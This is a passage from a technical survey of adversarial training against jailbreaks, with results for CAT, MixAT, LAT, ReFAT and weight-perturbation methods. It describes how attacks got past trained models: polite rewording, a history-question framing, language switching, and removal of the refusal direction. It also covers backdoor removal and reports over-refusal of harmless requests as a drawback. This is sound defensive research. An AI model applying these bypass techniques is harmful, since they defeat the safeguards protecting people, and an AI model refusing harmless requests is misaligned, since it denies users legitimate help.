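The bound is lower if no singular value of the model's embedding matrix is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty, β · Σ(σᵢ − average σ)², to the CAT loss to pull the singular values toward their average. They call the method ER-CAT.

They tested it on 100 harmful requests with five attempts each and reported the average success rate. They measured utility by how often a judge model preferred the answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, after correcting for length.

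| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
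| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT preserved much more utility on Vicuna and Mistral but made them somewhat less robust. It made Llama 2 more robust with little loss of utility. On Llama 3.1, it lowered the win rate by 16 points and improved robustness very little.

The penalty may not have caused these differences. ER-CAT also gave the adversarial losses a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, and a lower weight could preserve utility by itself. Changing β from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to the way their optimiser rescales gradients. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would help to separate the two effects.

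The table also shows that plain CAT cut Mistral's win rate from 91.0% to 15.8%, a much larger drop than the original paper's benchmarks suggested.

### Training on short suffixes

The in-context-learning approach began with training on tokens. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied how long the training suffixes need to be. They used a similar linear model and proved a bound whose length-dependent term is proportional to M_test² / M_train⁴, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in testing and training. This term stays the same if M_train grows with the square root of M_test, so training suffixes need to be only twice as long to withstand test suffixes four times as long.

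They then trained five chat models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate correlated with √M_test / M_train on every model, with coefficients above 0.7. This supports the idea that success rises with test suffix length and falls with training suffix length. It doesn't establish the square root, since a success rate that depended on M_test / M_train would probably also correlate with √M_test / M_train. For other suffix attacks, the correlation was often missing, in some cases because training had already reduced their success rates to almost zero.

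Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. Training Vicuna this way took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes. It also reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 84% to 42%. Training on longer suffixes didn't lower that rate further, and with 50-token suffixes it was 55%. Utility fell, though the models still had win rates near or above 50% against Davinci003.

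### Combining paraphrases with embedding perturbations

CAT protects models better against suffixes than against paraphrases. When Dékány and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B with CAT, GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 5%, but PAIR's fell only from 82.5% to 72.5%. A paraphrase can be far from the original request in embedding space, outside the range of the small perturbations used in training.

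For about half of the batches, MixAT first rewords the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then runs the PGD attack on the embeddings of the reworded request. For the rest, it attacks the original request, as CAT does. The losses are the same as before.

The researchers tested each model with direct requests and six kinds of attack, and counted a request as broken if any of these worked. The table gives the share of 40 requests broken. The last column covers a version that also trains on some GCG suffixes.

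| Model | No defence | CAT | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 70% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | – |

R2D2 scored 77.5% on Zephyr. MixAT's gains are large enough to matter even with 40 requests, and both kinds of perturbation contribute to them. Zephyr trained on paraphrases alone also scored 77.5%, and GCG succeeded on 55% of requests. Alternating between paraphrases and embedding attacks, instead of combining them, gave 22.5%.

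The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes during training. Computing them all in advance on the original model raised the share of requests on which attacks succeeded from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. MixAT took less processor time than CAT on Zephyr, partly because it used fewer training steps, but adding GCG made training take nearly eight times as long.

Results for the same attack can differ greatly between papers. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to Zephyr trained with CAT and 60% with R2D2. Dékány and colleagues tested released versions of both models and got 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2, which reverses the ranking.

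### Giving more weight to hard examples

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over the harmful examples in a batch, so a few requests on which the attack works well may have little influence. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes WARDEN, which keeps the same attack but gives more weight to examples with higher losses. An example with loss L gets a weight proportional to exp(L/t). If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3, the third gets 79% of the total weight when t = 1 and 38% when t = 10. WARDEN adjusts t during training, either by learning it along with the model's parameters or by solving for the best value at each step.

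The table shows some of the results on 40 requests, averaged over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

| Model and base method | How WARDEN sets t | Attack success, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, CAPO | Solved | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral, CAPO | Solved | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Llama 3, CAT | Learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
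| Llama 3, CAT | Solved | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3, MixAT | Learned | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% |

CAPO's result on Mistral is the most convincing, because attack success fell by more than half with little increase in refusals. On Zephyr and in one of the Llama 3 runs, much of the gain may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. The evaluation also leaves out PAIR and other paraphrasing attacks, against which CAT was weakest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting the attacks seen in training doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

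### Over-refusal

The main drawback of this kind of training is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests. Common benchmarks can miss it because knowledge tests such as MMLU usually run without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model may refuse most requests in a chat and still score well without the template. When they asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template on, the R2D2 model refused 308 and Zephyr with CAT refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. The two CAPO models refused at most two.

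Part of the cause is the wording of the training data. Most of the harmful requests are commands, and the models learned to associate that style with refusal. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". It also answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions. It complied with 12.5% of the harmful requests when they were reworded politely, although GCG and AutoDAN had failed on all 40 originals. CAT reduced compliance with the polite requests from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr, but CAPO raised it from 5% to 10% on Gemma. The true figures may be higher, because the judge wrongly marked several answers as safe.

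A harder test of over-refusal is XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch it. *MixAT* gives the share that each model answered:

| Model | No defence | CAT | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 98.8% | 50.8% | 74.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 98.8% | 42.0% | 47.2% | – |

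R2D2 on Zephyr answered 33.6% of the XSTest requests. Except for MixAT on Zephyr, the trained models refused about half of the XSTest requests or more. Refusal rates were much lower on the set of 40 simple requests used for CAT and WARDEN. For example, Qwen 2.5 14B with CAT answered 92.5% of the simple requests but only 52.4% of XSTest. Some of the robustness in all these results therefore probably comes from a general tendency to refuse, which a developer could produce without adversarial training.

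Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and utility after training. These methods usually train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, which developers can scale up or down. On Zephyr, Dékány and colleagues found that scaling the MixAT adapter to between half and full strength kept good robustness with little loss of utility. Above full strength, attacks succeeded less often, but the model began to refuse too much.

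## Adversarial training on perturbed hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a language model's activations in the layers after the embeddings. Researchers hope that these deeper layers represent what a request means rather than how it is worded, so that one perturbation can stand in for many different prompts.

### Untargeted perturbations

To describe the method, split the model into a lower part f and an upper part g, so that its output is g(f(x)). In a language model, f(x) contains one vector for each token. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, trained models on the objective

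min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

This is the usual min–max objective with δ added to f(x) instead of x. PGD searches for the worst δ by running only the upper part of the model, and training then updates the weights of both parts. The attack is untargeted, meaning it raises the loss on the desired output y without specifying what the model should produce instead.

Casper and colleagues wanted to fix failures that developers haven't found, including ones that only an unusual prompt would trigger, rather than to stop someone who can edit activations. Many activations within the budget don't correspond to any real input, so the training covers more cases than prompts can reach. To keep the perturbations fairly realistic, they clipped the perturbed activations to the range found in the current batch.

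They tested the method by planting trojans, also called backdoors, which make a model give a chosen response when a trigger appears. They then trained the models further on clean data, comparing LAT with input-level adversarial training and with random perturbations of the activations. On an image classifier, they measured how well each method combined clean accuracy with robustness. LAT's gain was 68% larger than input-level training's, both for unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by natural image features, and for a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%.

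The results for Llama 2 7B were mixed. The researchers planted eight trigger words that made the model produce nonsense strings, then perturbed layer 4 of 32 while training on clean data. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations did with one dataset but worse with another, although the trojans were the same. Under some settings, all three methods made a trojan more entrenched. The study didn't test jailbreaks.

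### Targeted perturbations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific goal. For each harmful request they had a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The attacker chooses δ to lower

−log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ))

and training then changes the weights to lower the same expression with the two answers exchanged:

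−log P(c | x, δ) − log(1 − P(r | x, δ))

If the refusal has a probability of 0.2 under attack and the harmful answer 0.4, the training loss is 1.61 + 0.51 = 2.12. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.01, the loss falls to 0.23. Neither term can fall below zero, so this version doesn't need the cut-off that CAT, the embedding method described earlier, uses for its away loss.

A further loss, computed without any perturbation, preserves normal behaviour on harmless conversations. For Llama 2, this was ordinary training on good answers. For Llama 3, the researchers penalised differences between the model's output probabilities and those of the original model, which generally worked better.

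They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. In the jailbreak experiments these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. PGD optimises the four perturbations jointly, but each has its own ℓ2 limit, so the attacker can't concentrate the total allowed perturbation in one layer.

The attacker perturbs activations only at the positions of the prompt. It searches for δ while the model processes the harmful answer, but training also has to apply that δ while the model processes the refusal. The prompt is the same in both cases, whereas a perturbation at the positions of the answer would be fitted to one text and applied to another.

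### What the perturbations add to refusal training

The jailbreak experiments combined LAT with refusal training and embedding-level adversarial training. The table compares this combination with refusal training alone on Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. AutoPrompt is an older gradient-guided search over tokens. The many-shot attack puts examples of compliance before the request.

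| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

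Refusal training accounted for 84% of the total reduction in success rate for both prefilling and GCG. Adding the perturbations halved the remaining success rate for prefilling and cut the rate for GCG by about three quarters, but the size of these further gains is uncertain because there were only three training runs. The clearest evidence that the perturbations help comes from PAIR, which succeeded more often after refusal training alone but much less often after the combined training. The combined training lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points, whereas refusal training alone did not lower it. The combined training also took nine times as many passes through the model.

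These results don't separate the effect of latent perturbations from that of embedding perturbations, because the researchers didn't report results for Llama 3 with embedding training alone. They did for Llama 2, where refusal and embedding training reduced prefilling success from 27.7% to 4.3% and GCG success from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness, but attack success was already low without it.

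Giving the attacker a specific goal during training seems to make the model more robust. When Sheshadri and colleagues used an untargeted attack instead, the trained model was about as robust or slightly less so against most attacks, but much less robust against prefilling and GCG. The untargeted version did less harm to general performance.

The success rates depend heavily on the judge. The researchers estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge marked as harmful were not. A second judge gave higher success rates but similar comparisons between methods. The researchers also jailbroke the trained Llama 3 manually by presenting a dangerous request as a history question for school.

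### Removing backdoors without the trigger

Developers can't easily train against a backdoor if they don't know its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether latent perturbations could make up for not knowing the trigger, using five models from a 2024 backdoor-finding competition. Each model answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret trigger.

The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In the LAT version, PGD perturbed the activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful answer, and DPO then trained it to prefer the harmless one despite the perturbation. The researchers also tried adding a competition entry's guesses at the triggers. The table gives the average score from a safety-rating model when the real trigger is present. Higher scores mean safer answers.

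| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

DPO alone made the backdoor in the fifth model stronger, with a score of −12.7. With LAT and guessed triggers, that model scored 2.4.

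LAT slightly reduced normal performance. On prompts without the trigger, LAT without guessed triggers lowered the safety score by 0.06 to 0.48 on three models compared with DPO, and raised it by 0.05 on another. The paper reports a loss of less than one percentage point on MMLU. Most of its results support this, but one model trained with guessed triggers lost 2.3 points.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers' suggestion that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survive safety training. The researchers didn't use the triggers or the backdoored answers, but they knew that the hidden behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, and they had examples of similar answers. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does couldn't give the attacker this target. Casper and colleagues studied a situation closer to that developer's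 on Llama 2, and their results were inconsistent.

### Unlearning and relearning

For unlearning, the attacker tries to bring back the forgotten material while the model is trained to suppress it. Sheshadri and colleagues added such an attack to a method for making Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. They scored how much knowledge of the books the model's answers showed, and the original model scored 53%. Training against the attack lowered the score from 3.8% to 1.2% when the questions were in Spanish, and from 11.6% to 3.9% when the prompt included a summary of the series. The model's MMLU score also fell, from 45.6% to 43.9%.

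The researchers then used two methods to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr 7B. Gradient ascent makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to move its activations for that text towards a fixed random vector. They tested both methods with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 62.5% on biology. Gradient ascent lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it further to 26.9%.

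The researchers then ran a fine-tuning attack. They trained the model repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material for up to 20 steps and recorded the highest score during training.

| Method | Biology after the attack | Cybersecurity after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not attacked | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4% | 40.0% |
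| RMU | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0% | 31.0% |

On average, two examples were enough to recover 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT therefore slowed relearning but didn't prevent it. The differences for RMU on biology could be due to chance, since the standard errors were 5.8 and 7.4 points. LAT perturbed activations during training, so any protection had to carry over to an attack that changed the weights.

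### Which layer to perturb

*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, by Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), proposes choosing which layer to perturb by its intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed to describe the activations that real inputs produce there. Suppose a layer has 1,000 coordinates but its activations vary along only 20 directions. On average, a random perturbation has only 2% of its squared length along those directions, so it mostly produces activations that no real input would. The researchers argue that training on these unrealistic activations improves robustness, while training on realistic ones improves accuracy on clean data. They therefore perturb the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension relative to its width.

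In BERT and similar encoder models, the perturbed layer was the last one. Perturbing this layer saves compute because PGD doesn't have to rerun the earlier layers. BERT trained this way to classify Yelp reviews had an average accuracy of 75.9% under three word-substitution attacks, compared with 8.0% after ordinary training and 10.6% after a method that perturbs embeddings. Its accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 97.0%.

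The pattern was reversed in Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, where the first layer had the lowest relative dimension. Applying the rule to chat models therefore means using ordinary embedding-level training. But Altinisik and colleagues tested robustness only on encoders, so they didn't show that this is the right choice for chat models.

Other studies don't settle the question. Casper and colleagues got their best results from an early layer, which roughly fits the rule, but Sheshadri and colleagues did better with four layers spread through the network. When they combined LAT with RMU, it worked best to perturb the layer just before the one whose activations RMU steers towards the random vector. Both groups found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer, so developers have to search for a good one.

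The size of the budget is also hard to choose. An ℓ2 budget allows the same change in every direction, but activations naturally vary much more in some directions than in others. In the Harry Potter experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues scaled the budget to this variation. Unlearning was weaker and did less damage to general performance, but they also changed how they updated the weights. Casper and colleagues tried a similar adjustment and found no clear difference.

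### Training without the refusal direction

PGD must search for a new perturbation at every training step. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the search with a perturbation that can be calculated directly. The method, ReFAT, builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. ReFAT estimates this direction at each layer by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

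Let r be that direction, scaled to length 1. To remove it from an activation h, subtract the part of h that lies along r:

h' = h − (r·h) r

For example, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5), r·h is 7, so h' = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). When Yu and colleagues use this as an attack on a finished model, they also add back the average of r·h for harmless requests. If that average is 1, the result is (1.4, 0.2). The activation then matches the harmless average along r and is unchanged in every direction perpendicular to r. During training, they skip adding the average to save compute.

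There is good evidence that real jailbreaks work partly in this way. GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks all shifted activations away from the refusal direction. Restoring the activations along that direction to their usual value for harmful requests mostly stopped the attacks from working.

They also claim that the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, but the evidence for this is weaker because they compared it with 99 random directions for each prompt, which is a weak baseline. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, PGD often succeeded where random perturbations of the same size almost never did.

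ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and half the time it removes the refusal direction from the model's activations. It recalculates this direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the activations change as the weights do. It usually removes the direction from the last three quarters of the layers. A training step takes about 2.5 passes through the model, compared with 22 for CAT or LAT.

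The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three judges. The LAT model is the one Sheshadri and colleagues released. The last column gives the MT-Bench conversation score.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Refusal direction removed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 53.3% | 7.24 |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 50.8% | 6.85 |
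| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 8.0% | 36.5% | 6.94 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 45.0% | 6.54 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 6.98 |

ReFAT did best against removal of the refusal direction, as expected, since it trains against this attack. Its result against PAIR is more informative because ReFAT never trained on paraphrased requests. LAT was slightly better than CAT against GCG but worse against PAIR, so this comparison gives no clear reason to prefer perturbing deeper layers over perturbing embeddings. The LAT model was also trained on different data from the other models.

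Refusal training alone did almost nothing against GCG here, although it reduced GCG's success from 19.7% to 3.9% in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that their version also trained the model away from harmful answers, while the version here only made refusals more likely. How much of the robustness can be attributed to the perturbations therefore depends on the kind of refusal training used as the control.

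GCG sometimes got past ReFAT by making the model switch to Italian or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues had estimated the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, and they suggest using more varied requests.

Two other methods avoid a gradient search. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) changes only the activation coordinates that matter most for safety. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains on random perturbations at selected layers.

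### Later tests

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that untargeted LAT at layer 4 of Llama 2 7B concentrated refusal in fewer directions. After training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. If LAT had instead spread refusal across many directions, removing a single one should do less damage.

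They then removed each model's own refusal direction and measured how often it still refused harmful requests. The refusal rate was 16.9% for LAT, 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for embedding-level training. The gap between LAT and the original could be chance, but embedding-level training clearly preserved more refusals. Removing the LAT model's direction also reduced refusals the most in the other two models. The study tested only one base model and one kind of attack, and it didn't cover targeted LAT.

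*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) used targeted LAT as a baseline for a defence that adjusts activations while the model runs. LAT made all four tested models safer. It reached a higher maximum safety score than the new defence on Qwen 2.5 7B and two Gemma 2 models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two defences made the model about equally safe, but LAT reduced its usefulness markedly more.

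The October 2026 paper *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, retrained three models with targeted LAT and tested them against seven attacks. The table shows some results before and after LAT. The attack columns show the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale of 0 to 100. TAP is an attack similar to PAIR, and CodeChameleon disguises requests as coding tasks. The last column is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model refused.

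| Model | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.9 → 6.9 | 34.3 → 17.7 | 23.3 → 19.9 | 5.6% → 21.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.8 → 4.5 | 21.2 → 7.8 | 22.3 → 19.2 | 10.0% → 38.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3 → 9.7 | 65.5 → 19.3 | 25.9 → 22.8 | 1.2% → 4.7% |

These results confirm the large gains against GCG but show little protection against requests disguised as code. ReFAT had the same weakness, with CodeChameleon scores between 18.7 and 22.3. The increase in refusals on Llama 3 is much larger than earlier tests suggested. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the model released by Sheshadri and colleagues answered 98% of the harmless requests from XSTest. Different test questions may explain part of the gap, but Chen and colleagues also used their own training data and settings.

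They argue that targeted LAT protects against too narrow a range of behaviour because the attacker always aims for similar harmful answers. Their alternative learns 512 perturbations of fixed length at an early layer, trained to cause large shifts in different directions at a later layer. It scores the shifts by the nuclear norm of their matrix, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Two identical shifts of length 1 score √2 (about 1.41), while two at right angles score 2.

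This method lowered the CodeChameleon scores to between 6.3 and 8.9. Models trained with it refused fewer harmless requests than models trained with targeted LAT, though Llama 3 still refused 19.5% of them. Developers of one of the methods ran the comparison, and they may have tuned their own method more carefully than the others.

Their controls on Qwen provide better evidence that the perturbations themselves improve robustness. Training on the same data without perturbations left the model more vulnerable than targeted LAT did, while training with varied perturbations made it more robust than either. The 64 most dissimilar perturbations worked as well as all 512, which suggests that variety matters more than number.

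## Adversarial training on perturbed weights in image classifiers

Robust overfitting can leave an adversarially trained network much less robust on new images than on its training images. In one run from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs withstood attacks on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. To narrow this gap, the paper introduced adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as its inputs.

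The weight changes exist only during training. AWP and the related methods below aim to improve accuracy on new images or robustness to perturbed inputs, not to defend against an attacker who edits the finished model. Tsai and colleagues, who study such attackers, draw this distinction. Researchers have since adapted one of these methods to make unlearning harder to reverse, but robustness to altered images is weak evidence of robustness to altered weights.

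### Perturbing inputs and weights together

AWP adds a second maximisation to the usual min–max objective:

min over θ of max over v of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

A single v has to serve the whole batch, and its size has a separate limit in each layer l:

‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖

In the main experiments γ was 0.005 or 0.01, so the attacker could change each layer by at most 1% of its norm.

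A training step has four parts:

1. Run ten PGD steps on the images.
2. Keep the perturbed images fixed and shift each layer's weights along the gradient of the batch's average loss, as far as the limit allows.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights.
4. Take an ordinary training step with that gradient and subtract the shift.

For example, suppose a layer has the weights (3, 4), which have length 5. With γ = 0.01, the shift can have length 0.05. If the loss rises fastest along the second coordinate, the shifted weights are (3, 4.05). If the gradient there is (1, 2) and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weights are (3, 4.05) − (0.1, 0.2) − (0, 0.05) = (2.9, 3.8). The shift cancels out, so it only affects where the gradient is measured.

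Perturbing the weights with one step gave almost the same robustness as five or ten, and alternating several times between perturbing the images and the weights added little. With one step, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) makes training take about 8% longer.

### Why a flat loss landscape might help

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights. It is flat around a trained network if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Flatness might narrow the gap between training and test robustness because the training and test images have slightly different landscapes. Suppose the training loss is kw² and the test loss is k(w − 0.3)². A network trained to the minimum at w = 0 then has a test loss of 0.09k, which is 0.9 in a sharp landscape with k = 10 and 0.09 in a flat one with k = 1.

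In the AWP experiments, the loss landscape stayed flat until test robustness peaked at epoch 103, then grew sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. Other improved versions of adversarial training also had flatter landscapes and smaller gaps. But a small gap doesn't guarantee high test robustness. Stopping training early gave the flattest landscape but not the best test robustness, because the network was robust on only about 60% of the training images.

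The AWP paper also gives a theoretical argument for the method. A known result bounds the expected test error by the sum of the training error, the average rise in training error under random weight noise, and a term that shrinks with more data. AWP reduces the worst rise, which is at least as large as the average. This lowers the bound but doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between training and test error.

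*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) tested the connection between flatness and robustness on a wide range of adversarially trained networks. It measured how much the loss on attacked images rose when the weights were changed at random, by up to half of each layer's norm. This rise had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images. For very small worst-case changes, the kind AWP trains against, the correlation was only 0.54. The worst-case measure is sensitive to the chosen size, which may explain part of the difference. Neither correlation shows that flatness causes robustness, since a method such as stronger data augmentation could improve both independently.

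The measure of flatness also has to allow for the scale of the weights. The largest curvature of one network was 1,990, but it fell to 505 when the researchers scaled the weights up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled them down. The network was equally robust in all three cases.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the AWP paper's results for a medium-sized network under a 20-step PGD attack. The best checkpoint is the version of the network with the highest test robustness during training, and the last is the version after 200 epochs.

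| Budget | Training | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Clean accuracy, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Inputs only | 52.8% | 44.4% | 85.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | With AWP | 55.4% | 54.7% | 82.0% |
| ℓ2, 128/255 | Inputs only | 69.2% | 65.9% | 89.6% |
| ℓ2, 128/255 | With AWP | 72.7% | 72.1% | 90.2% |

AWP nearly eliminated the decline in robust accuracy late in training. For the ℓ∞ budget, it raised robust accuracy by 10.3 points at the last checkpoint but only 2.6 at the best one, so developers who already keep the best checkpoint should expect the smaller gain. With the same budget, it lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. On a larger network, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.6% to 54.0%.

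Stutz and colleagues found an even smaller advantage. AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.2% to 45.7% at the end of training, but only from 45.4% to 46.4% with early stopping. They used 1,000 test images, so a difference of one point could easily be due to chance. Averaging the weights over the course of training, a much simpler technique, reached 47.0% with early stopping.

The direction of the weight change matters. In the AWP paper, random changes of up to 30% of the weights' norm hardly improved test robustness, and changes of 60% or more reduced it. Adversarial changes of between 0.1% and 1% improved it.

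### When the weight perturbation is too large

In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) varied the size of AWP's weight perturbation from zero to eight times the usual limit. Small perturbations somewhat improved the best robustness to image attacks, but large ones reduced it significantly. The researchers attribute the reduction to the network's limited capacity, since resisting large weight changes uses capacity needed to resist image attacks. On this view, AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, and robustness to weight changes has no benefit of its own.

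The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The AWP researchers had also seen robustness fall when they doubled the larger of their two usual limits on perturbation size, which they attributed to large perturbations making the network hard to train. It would be useful to test larger networks, which should tolerate larger weight perturbations if capacity is the cause.

Yu and colleagues then divided the attacked training images by their loss. Perturbing the weights to raise the loss on low-loss images was enough to stop robust overfitting. Doing the same with high-loss images didn't stop it and made the network less robust. This suggests that the overfitting comes from memorising images the network already handles well.

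Robust Weight Perturbation (RWP) shifts the weights only to raise the loss on images whose loss is at most 1.7. A loss of 1.7 means the network gives the correct label a probability of about 18%, compared with 10% for a random guess among ten classes. The weight attack takes up to ten steps and stops early if every image in the batch is above the threshold. Early in training, most images are above it, so RWP does not perturb the weights.

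The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The C&W attack uses a different loss from ordinary PGD.

| Training | Medium network, PGD, best | Medium network, PGD, last | Large network, PGD | Large network, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 52.3% | 45.1% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| With AWP | 55.5% | 54.6% | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| With RWP | 58.6% | 58.0% | 62.9% | 56.6% |

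On the large network, RWP's lead over AWP is 4.3 points under PGD but only 0.8 under C&W, so testing with PGD alone makes the improvement look much bigger than it is. But when both methods were combined with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, RWP led by 1.3 points under PGD and 2.2 under C&W. RWP also kept clean accuracy slightly higher than AWP did.

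### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the weights but leaves the inputs alone. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed it to improve accuracy on ordinary new data. Its objective is

min over θ of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v) + λ‖θ‖²

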